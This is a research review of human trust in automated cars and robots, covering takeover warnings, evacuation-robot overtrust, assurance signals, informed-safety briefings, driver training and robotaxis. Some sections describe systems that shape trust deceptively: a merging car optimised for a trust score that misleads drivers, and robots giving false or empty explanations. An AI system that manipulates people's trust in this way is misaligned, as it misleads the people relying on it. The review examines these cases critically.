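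### Warnings and silent failures

In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings from 50 people, aged 19 to 39, who each made four drives of about five minutes in a simulated Level 3 car. On every drive, the automation began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. On two of the drives, one in light traffic and one in heavy traffic, a message told the driver to brake. No message appeared on the other two, which were also split between light and heavy traffic.

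Average trust was 4.66 out of 7 after drives with the warning and 3.90 after drives without it. The warning raised trust by more than a point in light traffic but by about half a point in heavy traffic. The trust score averages people's answers on whether they understood the system, agreed with its decisions and found it trustworthy, so some of the difference may come from understanding rather than trust.

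People trusted the car more when it gave warnings, and the warnings also seem to have made the drives much safer. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of the same project, gives a collision probability of 6 per cent with warnings and up to 52 per cent without them.

It doesn't follow that trust made anyone safer. The warning could have raised trust and prevented crashes independently, or people could have lowered their ratings because they had just crashed. Despite its title, the 2026 paper by Correa-Jullian and colleagues reports only trust ratings and leaves the crash data to later work. They would need to test whether drivers who trusted the car more before a drive reacted more slowly during it.

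Despite the warnings, the share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated car fell from 74 per cent before the session to 28 per cent afterwards. The two drives without warnings probably account for some of this fall, but every participant had also watched the software tailgate four times in about 20 minutes.

A warning can also lower trust by revealing a problem the driver would otherwise have missed. *Under pressure* compared two faults in a simulated automated car: a ransom demand on the car's screen, and turn signals that stopped working without any warning. The ransom demand lowered trust more. The researchers point out that people who are busy with something else often miss silent faults, although a ransom demand is also more alarming than a broken turn signal. In Correa-Jullian and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, drivers could often not miss the silent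 failure because it ended in a crash.

### Where drivers expect trouble

Whether a takeover request seems like a failure probably also depends on whether the driver expected the car to cope. In *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020) compared what engineers and users expected of a converted Renault Twizy that a Dutch research programme was developing for a university campus. Three of the car's engineers viewed nine traffic situations from above and rated how reliably the finished car would handle each one, on a scale from one to five. Then 62 students and university staff approached the same situations in a simulator, which stopped before the car did anything, and rated how sure they were that it would cope.

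The users were less confident than the engineers about passing a bus, stopping at a pedestrian crossing and dealing with a roadblock (median ratings of 3 and 4 in each case). They were more confident about a junction with a crossing lorry (4 and 3) and a hill with possible oncoming traffic (5 and 4). There was no significant difference in the other four situations.

The users seem to have judged the car partly by what they could see themselves. A lorry is hard for a person to overlook, and many users assumed the sensors would detect it. The engineers were less sure, and also worried about programming the car to obey the rules of the road. If the car handed back control at that junction, many drivers would be surprised and would probably think something had gone wrong.

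Walker and colleagues acknowledge that three engineers is a very small sample and that nobody yet knew how reliable the car would be, so the comparison cannot show which group was right. Some of the agreement between the groups is also doubtful. Both had a median rating of 4 for the roundabout, but the published spread implies that the engineers' ratings were 1, 4 and 5. Users' general trust in automated cars rose slightly during the session, from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale, although they had not seen the car deal with any of the nine situations.

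### When a working mechanism changes trust

A working safety mechanism seems to raise trust when people can see the danger it removes, or when they have experienced the same car without it. It tends to lower trust when it interrupts a drive that seemed to be going well and gives the driver a difficult task. Trust may hardly change when the driver already knows why the interruption might happen. After a single takeover request or safe stop, trust may return to its earlier level within minutes.

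These conclusions come almost entirely from simulator studies, where a crash puts no one in danger. *Do you trust me?* describes a test with a real vehicle, in which a person in the back seat secretly did some of the driving. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants let the car swerve around a hazard that appeared suddenly. The researchers took this as a sign of trust, but they did not ask participants about it, and some may have been too startled to act.

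Ratings of trust can also miss changes in behaviour. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a voice assistant gave drivers information about takeover requests. When it gave information only on demand, drivers obeyed fewer requests if the information was accurate 67 per cent of the time than if it was always accurate, but their ratings of trust did not change.

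Most of these studies also lasted an hour or two, while a commuter might use the same car for years. Nkusi and colleagues ran a longer study, with five 25-minute city drives spread over about nine to thirteen days. Their simulated car had Level 2 automation, so drivers had to keep watching the road. One group of 22 people had a car that handled everything until the last drive, and another group of 23 received five takeover requests on every drive. Average trust was 3.54 out of 5 in the first group and 3.21 in the second.

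Near the end of the last drive, the automation failed without alerting the driver, and the car headed for a construction barrier. In the group that had received no takeover requests, 19 of the 22 drivers reacted only after passing a speed-limit sign 50 metres before the barrier, and two hit the barrier. Drivers who were used to takeover requests intervened better.

The requests may not explain all of this. The researchers tested the two groups in different months and did not assign people to them at random, and the second group already trusted the car less before its first drive. But if regular requests do keep drivers alert, a carmaker that eliminated most of them could raise trust ratings but leave drivers less ready for the remaining failures.

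## Robots that show people what they are doing

A takeover request alerts a driver when her car reaches a limit. Robots can also give signals while they are working normally, such as a box on a screen around the object a robotic arm is about to pick up, or an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed. Researchers call these signals algorithmic assurances. They are meant to help people match their trust to what the robot is doing and how well it can do it. Without them, people have to judge a robot by its past performance and appearance, and an experiment from 2016 suggests people can do this badly.

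### Following a robot that got lost

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. On some trips, a hidden researcher first steered it into the wrong room and around in a circle twice. While the volunteer sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had used to enter.

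All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it get lost minutes before. The researchers tested 16 more people with other failures. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another version, during the emergency the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way. Most people still did not leave by the safe route they already knew, and some headed for the dark room.

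The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. But people may also have had some reason to follow it. A robot that takes a wrong turn to a meeting room might still be able to find the exits, and volunteers may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because people could see that the robot was sending them somewhere useless, but only a few people faced that choice.

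Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019), 480 people moved through a simulated office on their own computers. When the robot led the way to an exit, 75 per cent followed it if it had made no mistakes, and 60 per cent if it had earlier taken them on a figure-of-eight detour. With 60 people in each group, that difference could be chance. When a crowd of animated figures ran the other way, 45 per cent followed the robot that had made no mistakes and 12 per cent followed the robot that had taken the detour, a difference too large to attribute to chance. People seem to have considered the robot's past performance mainly when they had somebody else to follow.

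*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 112 people in a real building, where a smoke alarm was set off without warning. About 95 per cent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) details one condition, in which 12 of 14 people followed a robot that had guided them to their room without any staged mistake. This confirms that people follow robots when an alarm sounds, but not that they ignore a robot's failures.

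*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in real danger may be more willing to shift responsibility to a robot, which would explain why they behave differently in simulations. Based on the 2016 result, Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to let people know when not to trust them.

### Seven kinds of assurance

Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, surveyed ways for robots to show people what they are doing. They define an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that can raise or lower a user's trust. They credit Sheridan and Hennessy with perhaps the earliest use of "assurance" in discussing people and machines. They also cite earlier work on related ideas, including e-commerce research on "trust cues" on websites and Lee and See's writing on the design of displays. Proofs and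 other evidence prepared for certification are "hard" assurances, which users seldom see. The survey covers "soft" assurances, which designers intend to affect users' trust and behaviour.

Israelsen and Ahmed sort assurances into seven classes according to how much the robot's main job depends on them. Their running example is an unmanned vehicle that leads a convoy through a road network while a pursuer hunts for it and a human supervisor watches.

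| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Value alignment | The vehicle has learned to avoid risks that its supervisor would avoid |
| Interpretable models | The supervisor can read the decision tree that selects each turn |
| Human-like behaviour | The vehicle starts towards a road and stops, to show that it can't take it |
| User interaction | The vehicle asks the supervisor for information about the pursuer |
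| Self-assessment | The vehicle reports how well its planner should cope with this road network |
| Information visualisation | A display shows how sensor errors could affect the mission |
| User assessment | The supervisor sees a high speed reading on a stationary vehicle and works out that its wheels are spinning |

Removing the assurance at the top of the table would change how the vehicle drives, so designers have to plan for the top rows from the start. The assurance at the bottom is a dial that doesn't affect the driving. Designers can add it at the last minute, but it will help only a supervisor who knows how to read it.

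The survey recommends calibrating what people do with a robot rather than what they say they feel. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match what they reported. They also warn that some features affect trust unintentionally. Old tyres or a large tool on the front of a robot might make people trust it less, however good its display is. The words on the side of the evacuation robot could have made people trust it more.

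### A robot arm that shows its target

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested several assurances on the same robot. They used shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software guesses which object she wants and helps her reach it. The software blends the two commands:

movement = (1 − α) × person's command + α × software's command

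The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the software's confidence in its prediction. Suppose a person pushes fully left towards a bottle, but the software predicts that she wants a cup to the right, and α is 0.7. The arm will move right at 40% of full speed, and she may not know why.

The researchers gave people four kinds of feedback about the software's guess:

- **Sparse visual:** a screen shows a box around the object the software has selected.
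- **Rich visual:** the screen shows boxes around all the candidates, with labels, confidence scores and colours from red to green.
- **Sparse audio:** a voice names the selected object whenever the selection changes.
- **Rich audio:** the voice reads out each candidate that scores above 40 per cent, with its score.

Twenty-five people from a university campus tried all four, plus the same assistance without feedback and the joystick alone. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on a top shelf and mustard bottles on a lower one. In the sorting task, they picked a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can from a clutter of six objects and put each in the right recycling bin.

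With each of the four kinds of feedback, the software's guess matched the person's goal for more of the time and changed less often than without feedback. The four kinds did not differ reliably from one another. The software was the same throughout, so people must have steered differently once they knew its guess.

Trust ratings were less consistent. In the sorting task, average trust was 5.52 out of 7 with sparse visual feedback and 4.56 without feedback. This was the only rise in either task that was statistically significant after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study makes several comparisons because each one is another opportunity for a chance difference to look like an effect. In the shelving task, the averages were 5.28 with sparse visual feedback and 4.40 without feedback.

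With the box on the screen, trust ratings rose by almost the same amount in sorting and shelving (0.96 and 0.88 points). The researchers did not test whether the two rises differed, so the results do not show that the box builds trust only in sorting. Belsare and colleagues think sparse feedback works best in cluttered scenes, and participants' preferences fit that view better than their trust ratings do. Thirteen of the 25 participants liked the rich display best for shelving, but only four did for sorting, where 12 preferred the single box. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

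The arm also worked better with feedback, so people may have trusted it more for the good reason that it went to the right object more often. The researchers did not vary how accurately the software guessed, so the study can't show whether the box would also make people trust the software less if it often guessed wrong. It could, because people who wanted the bottle would see the mistake when the box appeared around the cup.

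### Being told and being asked

The people with the joystick could act on what they saw. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) studied people who learn what a robot knows but may have no say in what it does next. They showed 200 online participants four videos of about two minutes each, in which an animated robot helped a human coach. The robot had access to a client's activity tracker and calendar. It told the coach that the client had been cycling or jogging, and that a calendar entry for "date night" might indicate intimate activity.

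The videos varied in three ways. Before the session, the robot either told the client what it had inferred or mentioned only the types of data it had downloaded. It either asked permission to share the information or did not. During the session, it either volunteered the information or waited for the coach to ask. Participants imagined they were the client and rated their trust in the robot from one to seven.

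| Information given to client | Asked permission | In the session | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | No | Volunteered information | 3.96 |
| Full | No | Waited for the coach | 4.10 |
| Little | Yes | Waited for the coach | 4.46 |
| Full | Yes | Volunteered information | 4.81 |

Clients trusted the robot more when it asked for permission, even if it had told them little. When it did not ask, giving them more information made little difference. This fits the interviews, in which the loan and job applicants said they wanted to influence a decision more than they wanted an explanation of it.

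Information may still help people who have some control, since trust was highest in the video that combined information and control. But the robot in that video also volunteered information, and the researchers used only four of the eight possible combinations, so they could not separate the effect of volunteering information from the effect of combining information with control.

In the videos where the robot asked permission, the client always agreed to share everything. The coach therefore received all the information, but viewers still trusted the robot more. They may reasonably have valued the chance to refuse. But a company could exploit the same reaction by adding a permission screen that nearly everyone accepts without reading.

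### A car that optimises for trust

Engineers can go further and make trust one of the goals in a robot's software. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) does this for an automated car that has to merge into a lane in front of a human driver, who can slow down to let it in or speed up to block it. If the car always gives way, drivers learn to block it. Earlier researchers dealt with this by making the car unpredictable, so that drivers stayed cautious.

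The software keeps an estimate, *p*, of how strongly the driver expects the car to give way. It runs from 0, if she is sure that the car will push in, to 1, if she is sure that it will yield. Her uncertainty, *H*, is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. With the researchers' weights, the two goals are:

trust cost = 0.9 × *H*² + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)²

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − *H*)² + 0.2 × *p*²

The software favours movements with a low cost. When *p* is 0.5 and the driver has no idea what the car will do, the trust cost is about 0.93. It falls to 0.20 when *p* is 0.9, but also to 0.28 when *p* is 0.1 and she is nearly certain that the car will push in. "Trust" in this formula therefore mostly means predictability and does not include danger. A separate rule, which is the same for every version of the car, rejects plans that the software rates as too risky.

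Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive against three versions of a simulated car, completing 20 consecutive merges with each. One version minimised the trust cost, another minimised the influence cost, and an adaptive version switched between the two. When asked whether they trusted the car to behave safely, drivers gave median ratings of 5 out of 7 to the trust version, 3 to the adaptive version and 2 to the influence version.

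Drivers also took advantage of the version they trusted most, making more progress at its expense as the merges went on. The adaptive version got drivers to yield about as well as the influence version did. Mun and colleagues say that the adaptive version "preserved" trust, but its median trust rating of 3 is below the middle of the scale.

The trust version was both more predictable and more willing to give way, so the ratings can't show which of the two qualities people liked. In a separate simulation, a predictable but assertive car did no better against simulated drivers than the trust version. Mun and colleagues conclude that a car needs to be unpredictable to influence drivers. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive when the car stayed predictable, which largely guaranteed this result. Real people might yield to a predictably assertive car, and might also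 trust it.

### Whether the signals are honest

A robot's signal is evidence of safety only if a less safe robot would have given a different one. Optimising for trust can break that connection, because the software will favour whatever raises its estimate of trust, whether or not it is related to safety. The merging car's safety rule limits the harm this can do, but the driver can't see the rule, only smooth, predictable merges that a car with a much weaker rule could also produce.

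The adaptive car switches to influence mode when fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges have succeeded, or when *p* rises above 0.7. A driver who has learned from several merges that the car gives way is therefore likely to find that it suddenly doesn't, so its past behaviour misleads her about the next merge. Drivers seem to have noticed this, since they rated their ability to anticipate the adaptive car at 4, compared with 6 for the trust version.

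Spoken or written explanations can mislead more directly. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) again used the simulated office, with a robot that had already made a mistake and a crowd running the other way. Without a message, 12 per cent of people followed the robot. When it asked them to follow "because I am a robot", which gave them no real reason to, 25 per cent did, although the increase was not statistically significant. The most effective message was that the robot knew the closest exit, and 44 per cent followed it, but the two exits were equally far away. The researchers warn that explanations may lead people to trust robots too much.

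A signal that is accurate about one thing can also mislead people about another. Israelsen and Ahmed describe small drones with human-like "eyes" that turned in the direction of flight and helped people predict where the drones would go. The eyes did not see anything, so someone who stepped in front of a drone because it seemed to be looking at her would have misunderstood the signal, even though it was working as intended.

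Designers sometimes have good reasons to want people to follow a robot's instructions. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) lists "Be authoritative" among its principles for evacuation robots, because people often fail to leave a burning building. Its first principle is "Do no harm", and Wagner would not deploy a robot until its developer had shown that it met this principle. "Do no harm" needs to come first because an authoritative robot could be just as persuasive when it points people to a dark room.

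Researchers could test whether a signal accurately reflects a robot's performance by secretly making the robot perform worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. For example, Belsare and colleagues could have made their software guess badly on half the trials. A box that showed the wrong guesses should lower trust on those trials, whereas a reassuring voice might keep it high on all of them. The voice could then produce higher average trust, even though the box would be more useful.

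Even a truthful warning may do little if it is too general. In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from robots. The robots' introductions included a statement that they could be wrong, and their advice was random. People still often changed their minds when a robot disagreed. The warning applied equally to all the advice, so it did not help them decide which advice to reject.

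## Telling passengers how the car can fail

A warning that a machine can be wrong is more useful if it explains when and why. In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) told passengers in a simulated driverless car how its camera and software could fail, then measured how much the passengers trusted the car and how they used an emergency stop. The paper introduced the idea of "informed safety", which means telling people about a system's safety limits so that they can trust it to the right degree. According to the University of Warwick's entry for the paper in a national research assessment, an SAE working group now uses the idea, and it is informing British and international standards.

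### Two rides around a campus

The simulator surrounded a real car body with a screen showing the Warwick campus, which most participants knew. The car drove itself at up to 30 miles an hour with Level 4 automation. Each participant sat in the front passenger seat and held an emergency stop button. One press made the car brake hard, and a second press let it continue.

A full run took about ten minutes and contained five hazards: a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction, a vehicle emerging from a side road, an approach to a roundabout where the car might speed up instead of braking, another vehicle with priority on a roundabout, and traffic lights in fog or rain. The researchers built a weak system that could handle one hazard and a strong one that could handle four.

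Of the 56 participants, eight could not finish because of simulator sickness or technical faults. Of the other 48, 21 rode twice in the weak system and 12 rode twice in the strong one, and both groups heard the explanation between the two runs. The remaining 15 were a control group that never heard an explanation.

A researcher read the explanation from a script with pictures. The script said that the supplier had saved money by fitting a single low-quality camera. Unlike a human driver, the camera had no sunglasses or wipers to use, and it might miss a pale object against a bright sky. The software was still being tested and might contain a programmer's mistake. It might also detect someone standing beside a zebra crossing but not apply the rule that she has priority. Khastgir and colleagues gave these reasons because a rule alone, such as "the system does not work in fog", would not help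 people predict trouble in low sun.

To make a simulated crash matter, the researchers turned the ride into a game. Participants earned one point for every second the car drove itself and 200 for stopping it when it could not handle a situation. They lost 200 points for an unneeded stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the run.

After each run, participants rated two kinds of trust from 0 to 100. Trust "in" the system meant trust in its capabilities, while trust "with" the system meant knowing its limits and working around them, as when someone makes phone calls only from rooms with a good signal. The second kind resembles the self-based trust that some defence staff described, because it depends partly on a person's own skill.

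### More trust and more unneeded stops

The table gives the averages for each run.

| | Weak system, before explanation | Weak system, after | Strong system, before explanation | Strong system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust "in" the system | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Trust "with" the system | 49.2 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 59.7 |
| Unneeded stops | 0.48 | 2.67 | 2.41 | 1.67 |
| Accidents | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

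With the weak system, average trust in the car doubled, and 19 of the 21 participants rated it higher than before. They also had far fewer accidents, but they made unnecessary stops more than five times as often. With the strong system, the changes in stops and accidents were small enough to be due to chance.

Khastgir and colleagues treat an unneeded stop as a sign of distrust, which makes the results for the weak system hard to reconcile. But the scoring gave even a trusting passenger a good reason to press the button. Suppose she thinks that the car will crash at the next hazard with probability *p*. Ignoring the few points she loses while the car stands still, her expected scores are:

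stop: 200*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 400*p* − 200

carry on: −10,000*p*

Stopping is the better choice whenever *p* is above 200/10,400, or about 2 per cent. Even the strong system failed at 20 per cent of hazards, so a passenger who knew only that figure should have stopped it at every hazard. A passenger who made an extra stop may have understood the stakes rather than distrusted the car.

Caution at the hazards does not explain all the extra stops. The weak system could handle only one of the five hazards, so someone who stopped it once at each would have made only one unneeded stop, but the average was 2.67. Unless people pressed the button repeatedly at the same hazard, they must also have stopped the car in ordinary traffic. The script seems to have made them warier in general, as well as at the places where the car was likely to fail.

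The researchers told participants that trust in a system means that "it does what it says on the box," which may have contributed to the higher trust ratings. After hearing about the cheap camera in the script, people expected little of the weak system, and it performed about as badly as they expected. Some of them may have rated it highly because the description was accurate, even though they didn't think the car was safe.

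This could also explain why the ratings of the two systems ended up so close. The strong system scored 21.8 points higher than the weak one before the explanation and only 5.1 points higher afterwards. Khastgir and colleagues suggest that the ratings converged because people had calibrated their trust. But the strong system still handled four times as many hazards, so well-calibrated ratings should have stayed further apart. The explanation may instead have made people distinguish less between the two systems.

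The evidence for that is not conclusive either. The test of whether trust rose more for the weak system than for the strong one narrowly missed statistical significance. Each of these participants also rode in only one of the systems, so none could compare them.

The accident figures better justify the similar ratings. After the explanation, people had accidents at nearly the same rate with the weak system (8 of 21) as with the strong one (5 of 12). Passengers were rating how safe they felt with a thumb on the button, so they had some reason to rate the two systems alike, although a passenger who fell asleep would be much safer with the strong one.

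### The crash before the rating

Every participant who rode in the weak system without an explanation had an accident, which ended the run, and then rated their trust. In the second run, 13 of the 21 avoided an accident, and they may have trusted the car more for that reason alone. Khastgir and colleagues could have checked this by comparing those 13 people's ratings with those of the eight who crashed again, but they did not report that comparison.

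Practice could also explain part of the fall in accidents. Most accidents happened because people pressed the button too late. Someone who has crashed once knows that the car needs time to stop and may press earlier on the next ride, regardless of what she has heard about cameras.

The early crashes affect the count of unneeded stops too. Runs that ended in a crash were shorter, so people had less time in which to stop the car unnecessarily. Stops per minute would have been a fairer measure than stops per run.

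The strong system's accident rate hardly changed between the two runs, yet trust in it rose by 16 points. Avoiding a crash therefore probably does not explain the whole effect, although people may have felt more comfortable on their second ride.

The researchers used a control group to check whether experience alone had raised trust. Eight members rode in the weak system and then the strong one, and seven rode in the opposite order. The researchers told all fifteen that the two systems came from different suppliers. Average trust did not change reliably between the first run and the second.

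But nobody in the control group rode in the weak system twice, so the experiment lacked the comparison it needed. Someone who switches to a different car has no particular reason to apply what she learned about the first. Khastgir and colleagues themselves say the control group's ratings cannot be compared with those of the other groups.

The control group's results also raise doubts about how well the ratings reflect performance. If people trusted the strong system more, trust should have risen among those who rode in it second and fallen among those who rode in it first. The researchers found no sign of this. The group had only 15 people, so the study could have missed a real difference, but they were the only participants who experienced both systems.

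### Leaving out the problems

*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites the Warwick experiment as part of the evidence that people who know a system's limits keep trusting it when it makes errors. An experiment that Beggiato and Krems published in 2013 is better evidence, because they kept the system the same and varied only what people had read about it. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes that experiment and a later study on real roads.

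The 51 participants used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Each drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Seventeen had read a correct description of the system. Another 17 had read an idealised description that left out the problems they would meet, and the rest had read one that added problems that never occurred.

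Trust grew steadily among the people who read the correct description. It started lower among those who had read about non-existent problems, but then grew in the same way. Among those who read the idealised description, trust started slightly higher, but then declined steadily and did not recover. Since all the groups used the same system on the same road, neither practice nor the failures themselves can explain why trust rose in two groups and fell in the third. A manufacturer that hides a car's limits may therefore lose more trust later than it gains in the showroom.

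With experience, all three groups came to understand the system more accurately. But people who had read the idealised description trusted the system less than those who had known from the start what it could do. Beggiato suggests that having to correct a wrong idea of the system lowers trust. These readers may also have felt misled.

The experiment also provides some of the evidence about judgement that the Warwick study lacks. During each drive, participants worked on a visual task that took their eyes off the road. The correctly informed drivers did less of the task when approaching a situation the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description cut back only after meeting the problem once. The correct description thus helped people pay attention at the right moments, which a higher trust rating would not show.

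However, people tended to forget problems they had read about but never encountered, and by the second drive they were already less alert to them. Beggiato studied 15 drivers on real roads, who read the owner's manual and then drove one route ten times in two months. They too gradually forgot the limits they had not encountered, and their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel.

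Drivers may forget warnings about rare failures, which is a serious problem for informed safety because these failures can be as dangerous as common ones. For example, a driver who reads a warning about fog in June may have forgotten it by November. The thesis recommends periodic reminders on the car's display.

### Knowledge before and during the ride

Khastgir and colleagues use the term "static knowledge" for what people learn before a journey, which can come from a briefing, a manual or earlier trips. Real-time knowledge is information about the car's condition, what it is doing now and what it is about to do. The takeover requests in the earlier experiments are a simple example. The researchers distinguish both kinds of knowledge from the ideas people pick up without trying, through advertisements, news reports or friends.

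A passenger with static knowledge knows that cameras work badly in fog, but not whether the camera has detected the traffic light ahead. The car cannot warn her about a light its software has missed. But if a screen showed everything the software had detected, she could see that the light was missing from it and press the button.

The Warwick participants had only static knowledge. One complained of "warnings from the car missing", and another managed to work with the system but found the near misses uncomfortable. Khastgir and colleagues think the lack of real-time information explains why the rise in trust "with" the system was not statistically significant. They did not test this, because nobody in the experiment received such information. Static knowledge may still have affected trust "with" the system, since the rise only narrowly missed significance.

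Static knowledge can take effort to use. *Effect of Knowledge of Automation Capability on Trust and Workload* (2019) reports that, in an exploratory simulator study with 15 people, learning about the car's capabilities raised both trust and workload. Workload rose more with a weak system than with a strong one. A passenger who has to watch for four kinds of failure on a ten-minute ride might reasonably prefer to drive herself. Khastgir and colleagues accept that a long list of warnings cannot make up for a very weak system.

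### Teaching drivers the limits

No published study appears to have repeated the Warwick experiment with the control group it lacked. Later researchers have mostly studied drivers instead of passengers, and tested different ways of teaching them what a car cannot do.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, randomly assigned 36 middle-aged and older drivers to three kinds of training on adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping. One group read extracts from owner's manuals, another studied a short illustrated guide on a tablet, and the third practised eight difficult situations in a simulator. The situations included a motorcycle riding off-centre in its lane and traffic cones that closed a lane without covering its markings. Within a week, all the drivers drove a real car with these systems, mostly on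 motorways.

All three kinds of training greatly improved scores on a test of what the systems could do, and most of the improvement lasted until after the drive. The tablet group did best on multiple-choice questions immediately after training, but its lead was no longer reliable after the drive. On the road, the tablet group switched on lane-keeping 1.40 times as often as the group with the manuals, and cruise control 1.45 times as often. Practice in the simulator had no clear advantage over reading.

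Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra activations as safer use. That could be right if drivers were switching the systems off before difficult stretches and on again afterwards. But a count of button presses does not show whether drivers chose the right moments, and with 12 people in each group, a few frequent users could have influenced the averages. The researchers wanted to help drivers calibrate their trust, but reported no measurements of it.

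The emphasis of training matters even when everything in it is true. In *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, Singer and colleagues trained 90 drivers to use the same real system under one of two invented names. The training for "AutonoDrive" stressed the system's capabilities, while the training for "DriveAssist" stressed its limitations. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, stressing capabilities made drivers overconfident even though the information was accurate.

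Training can also improve what people do without changing how much they trust the car. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, divided 48 new drivers in China into three equal groups before they used a simulated Level 3 car. The first group learned only how to operate the car. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibilities, and the third learned all of this and practised takeovers. After a takeover request, drivers in the second and third groups looked at the road and took over sooner than those in the first. Those who had practised also steered more smoothly. Trust did not differ reliably between the groups, but with only 16 drivers in each, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

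In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control influenced how they reacted when it failed, but that their trust in it did not. If that is generally true, a trust questionnaire is a poor way to judge whether a safety briefing has worked.

Participants in most of these studies had to take the training, whereas car owners can ignore it. The AAA Foundation (2026) designed a road study closer to ordinary ownership. Drivers took an electric car on a 107-mile route and could choose whether to use the training. Half could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages at set points along the route. Such messages could remind drivers of one of the car's limits shortly before they encounter it.

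DeGuzman (2023) argues that drivers cannot be expected to learn and remember all of a driving system's limitations, and reports mixed evidence on whether knowing them changes trust or reliance. Wang and colleagues describe later work by DeGuzman and Donmez, in which drivers who learned about their own responsibilities took over faster than those who learned about the system's limitations. A driver who keeps watching the road is prepared even for failures that nobody has listed. Learning about a driver's responsibilities is less useful to a passenger in a driverless car, who has agreed to let the car drive and needs to know when to press the button.

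## Robotaxis and driverless ferries in public service

The passengers in the Warwick simulator held a stop button throughout the ride. In a working robotaxi, a driverless car that people hail with an app, a passenger may not be able to find one. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, describe a ride in China during which the car slowed down abnormally. Deng panicked and wanted to get out but couldn't see an emergency button, and eventually found a phone icon on the screen. A remote safety driver then took over and stopped the car, but nobody told Deng afterwards what had gone wrong.

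### Protection the passenger may never see

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis in a growing number of American cities. The main Chinese operators are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Apollo Go had provided 17 million rides by November 2025. The cars have Level 4 automation.

Much of the protection for robotaxi passengers is in place before they book a ride. A company usually starts in a few districts with a safety operator on board, an employee who can take over the driving. It removes the safety operator only after a period of testing, and expands as the authorities grant permits. Many services keep to roads they have tested and pick people up only at fixed points, and some stop running in extreme weather. The cars combine cameras, radar and laser sensors, so one kind may detect what another misses.

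Remote staff can step in if the car gets into difficulty during the ride, but the passenger is more likely to notice that the car drives cautiously, tells her to fasten her seat belt and shows the road ahead on a screen. She may also have an SOS button and a hammer for breaking the window. Some operators publish crash statistics, but she probably won't look them up before booking.

Deng and He found that operators explained the emergency equipment badly. In Pony.ai's cars, the SOS button was inconspicuous, above the front passenger seat, and nothing in the car explained it. One safety video told passengers to press a release button to open the door in an emergency, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice.

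### What riders in China trusted

Deng and He interviewed 18 people who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months. Sixteen had used Apollo Go, and the number of rides ranged from one to more than 100. The researchers also took 22 rides themselves in three cities and kept diaries, which let them check some of what the interviewees said. For example, one woman found it reassuring that the car wouldn't start until she had buckled up, but on one of the researchers' rides the car drove off before the researcher had buckled up.

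Several people relied on the government's judgment that the cars were fit to operate. One reasoned that the authorities would not allow them on the road unless they were reasonably capable. Another felt reassured because the companies had opened the service city by city, at first with safety operators on board. A man who roughly understood the software said he trusted it "very much" because he knew which road conditions it could handle. Others mentioned that the car visibly drove with caution, for example by keeping to a moderate speed and giving way to pedestrians. Trust also grew as people took more rides without incident.

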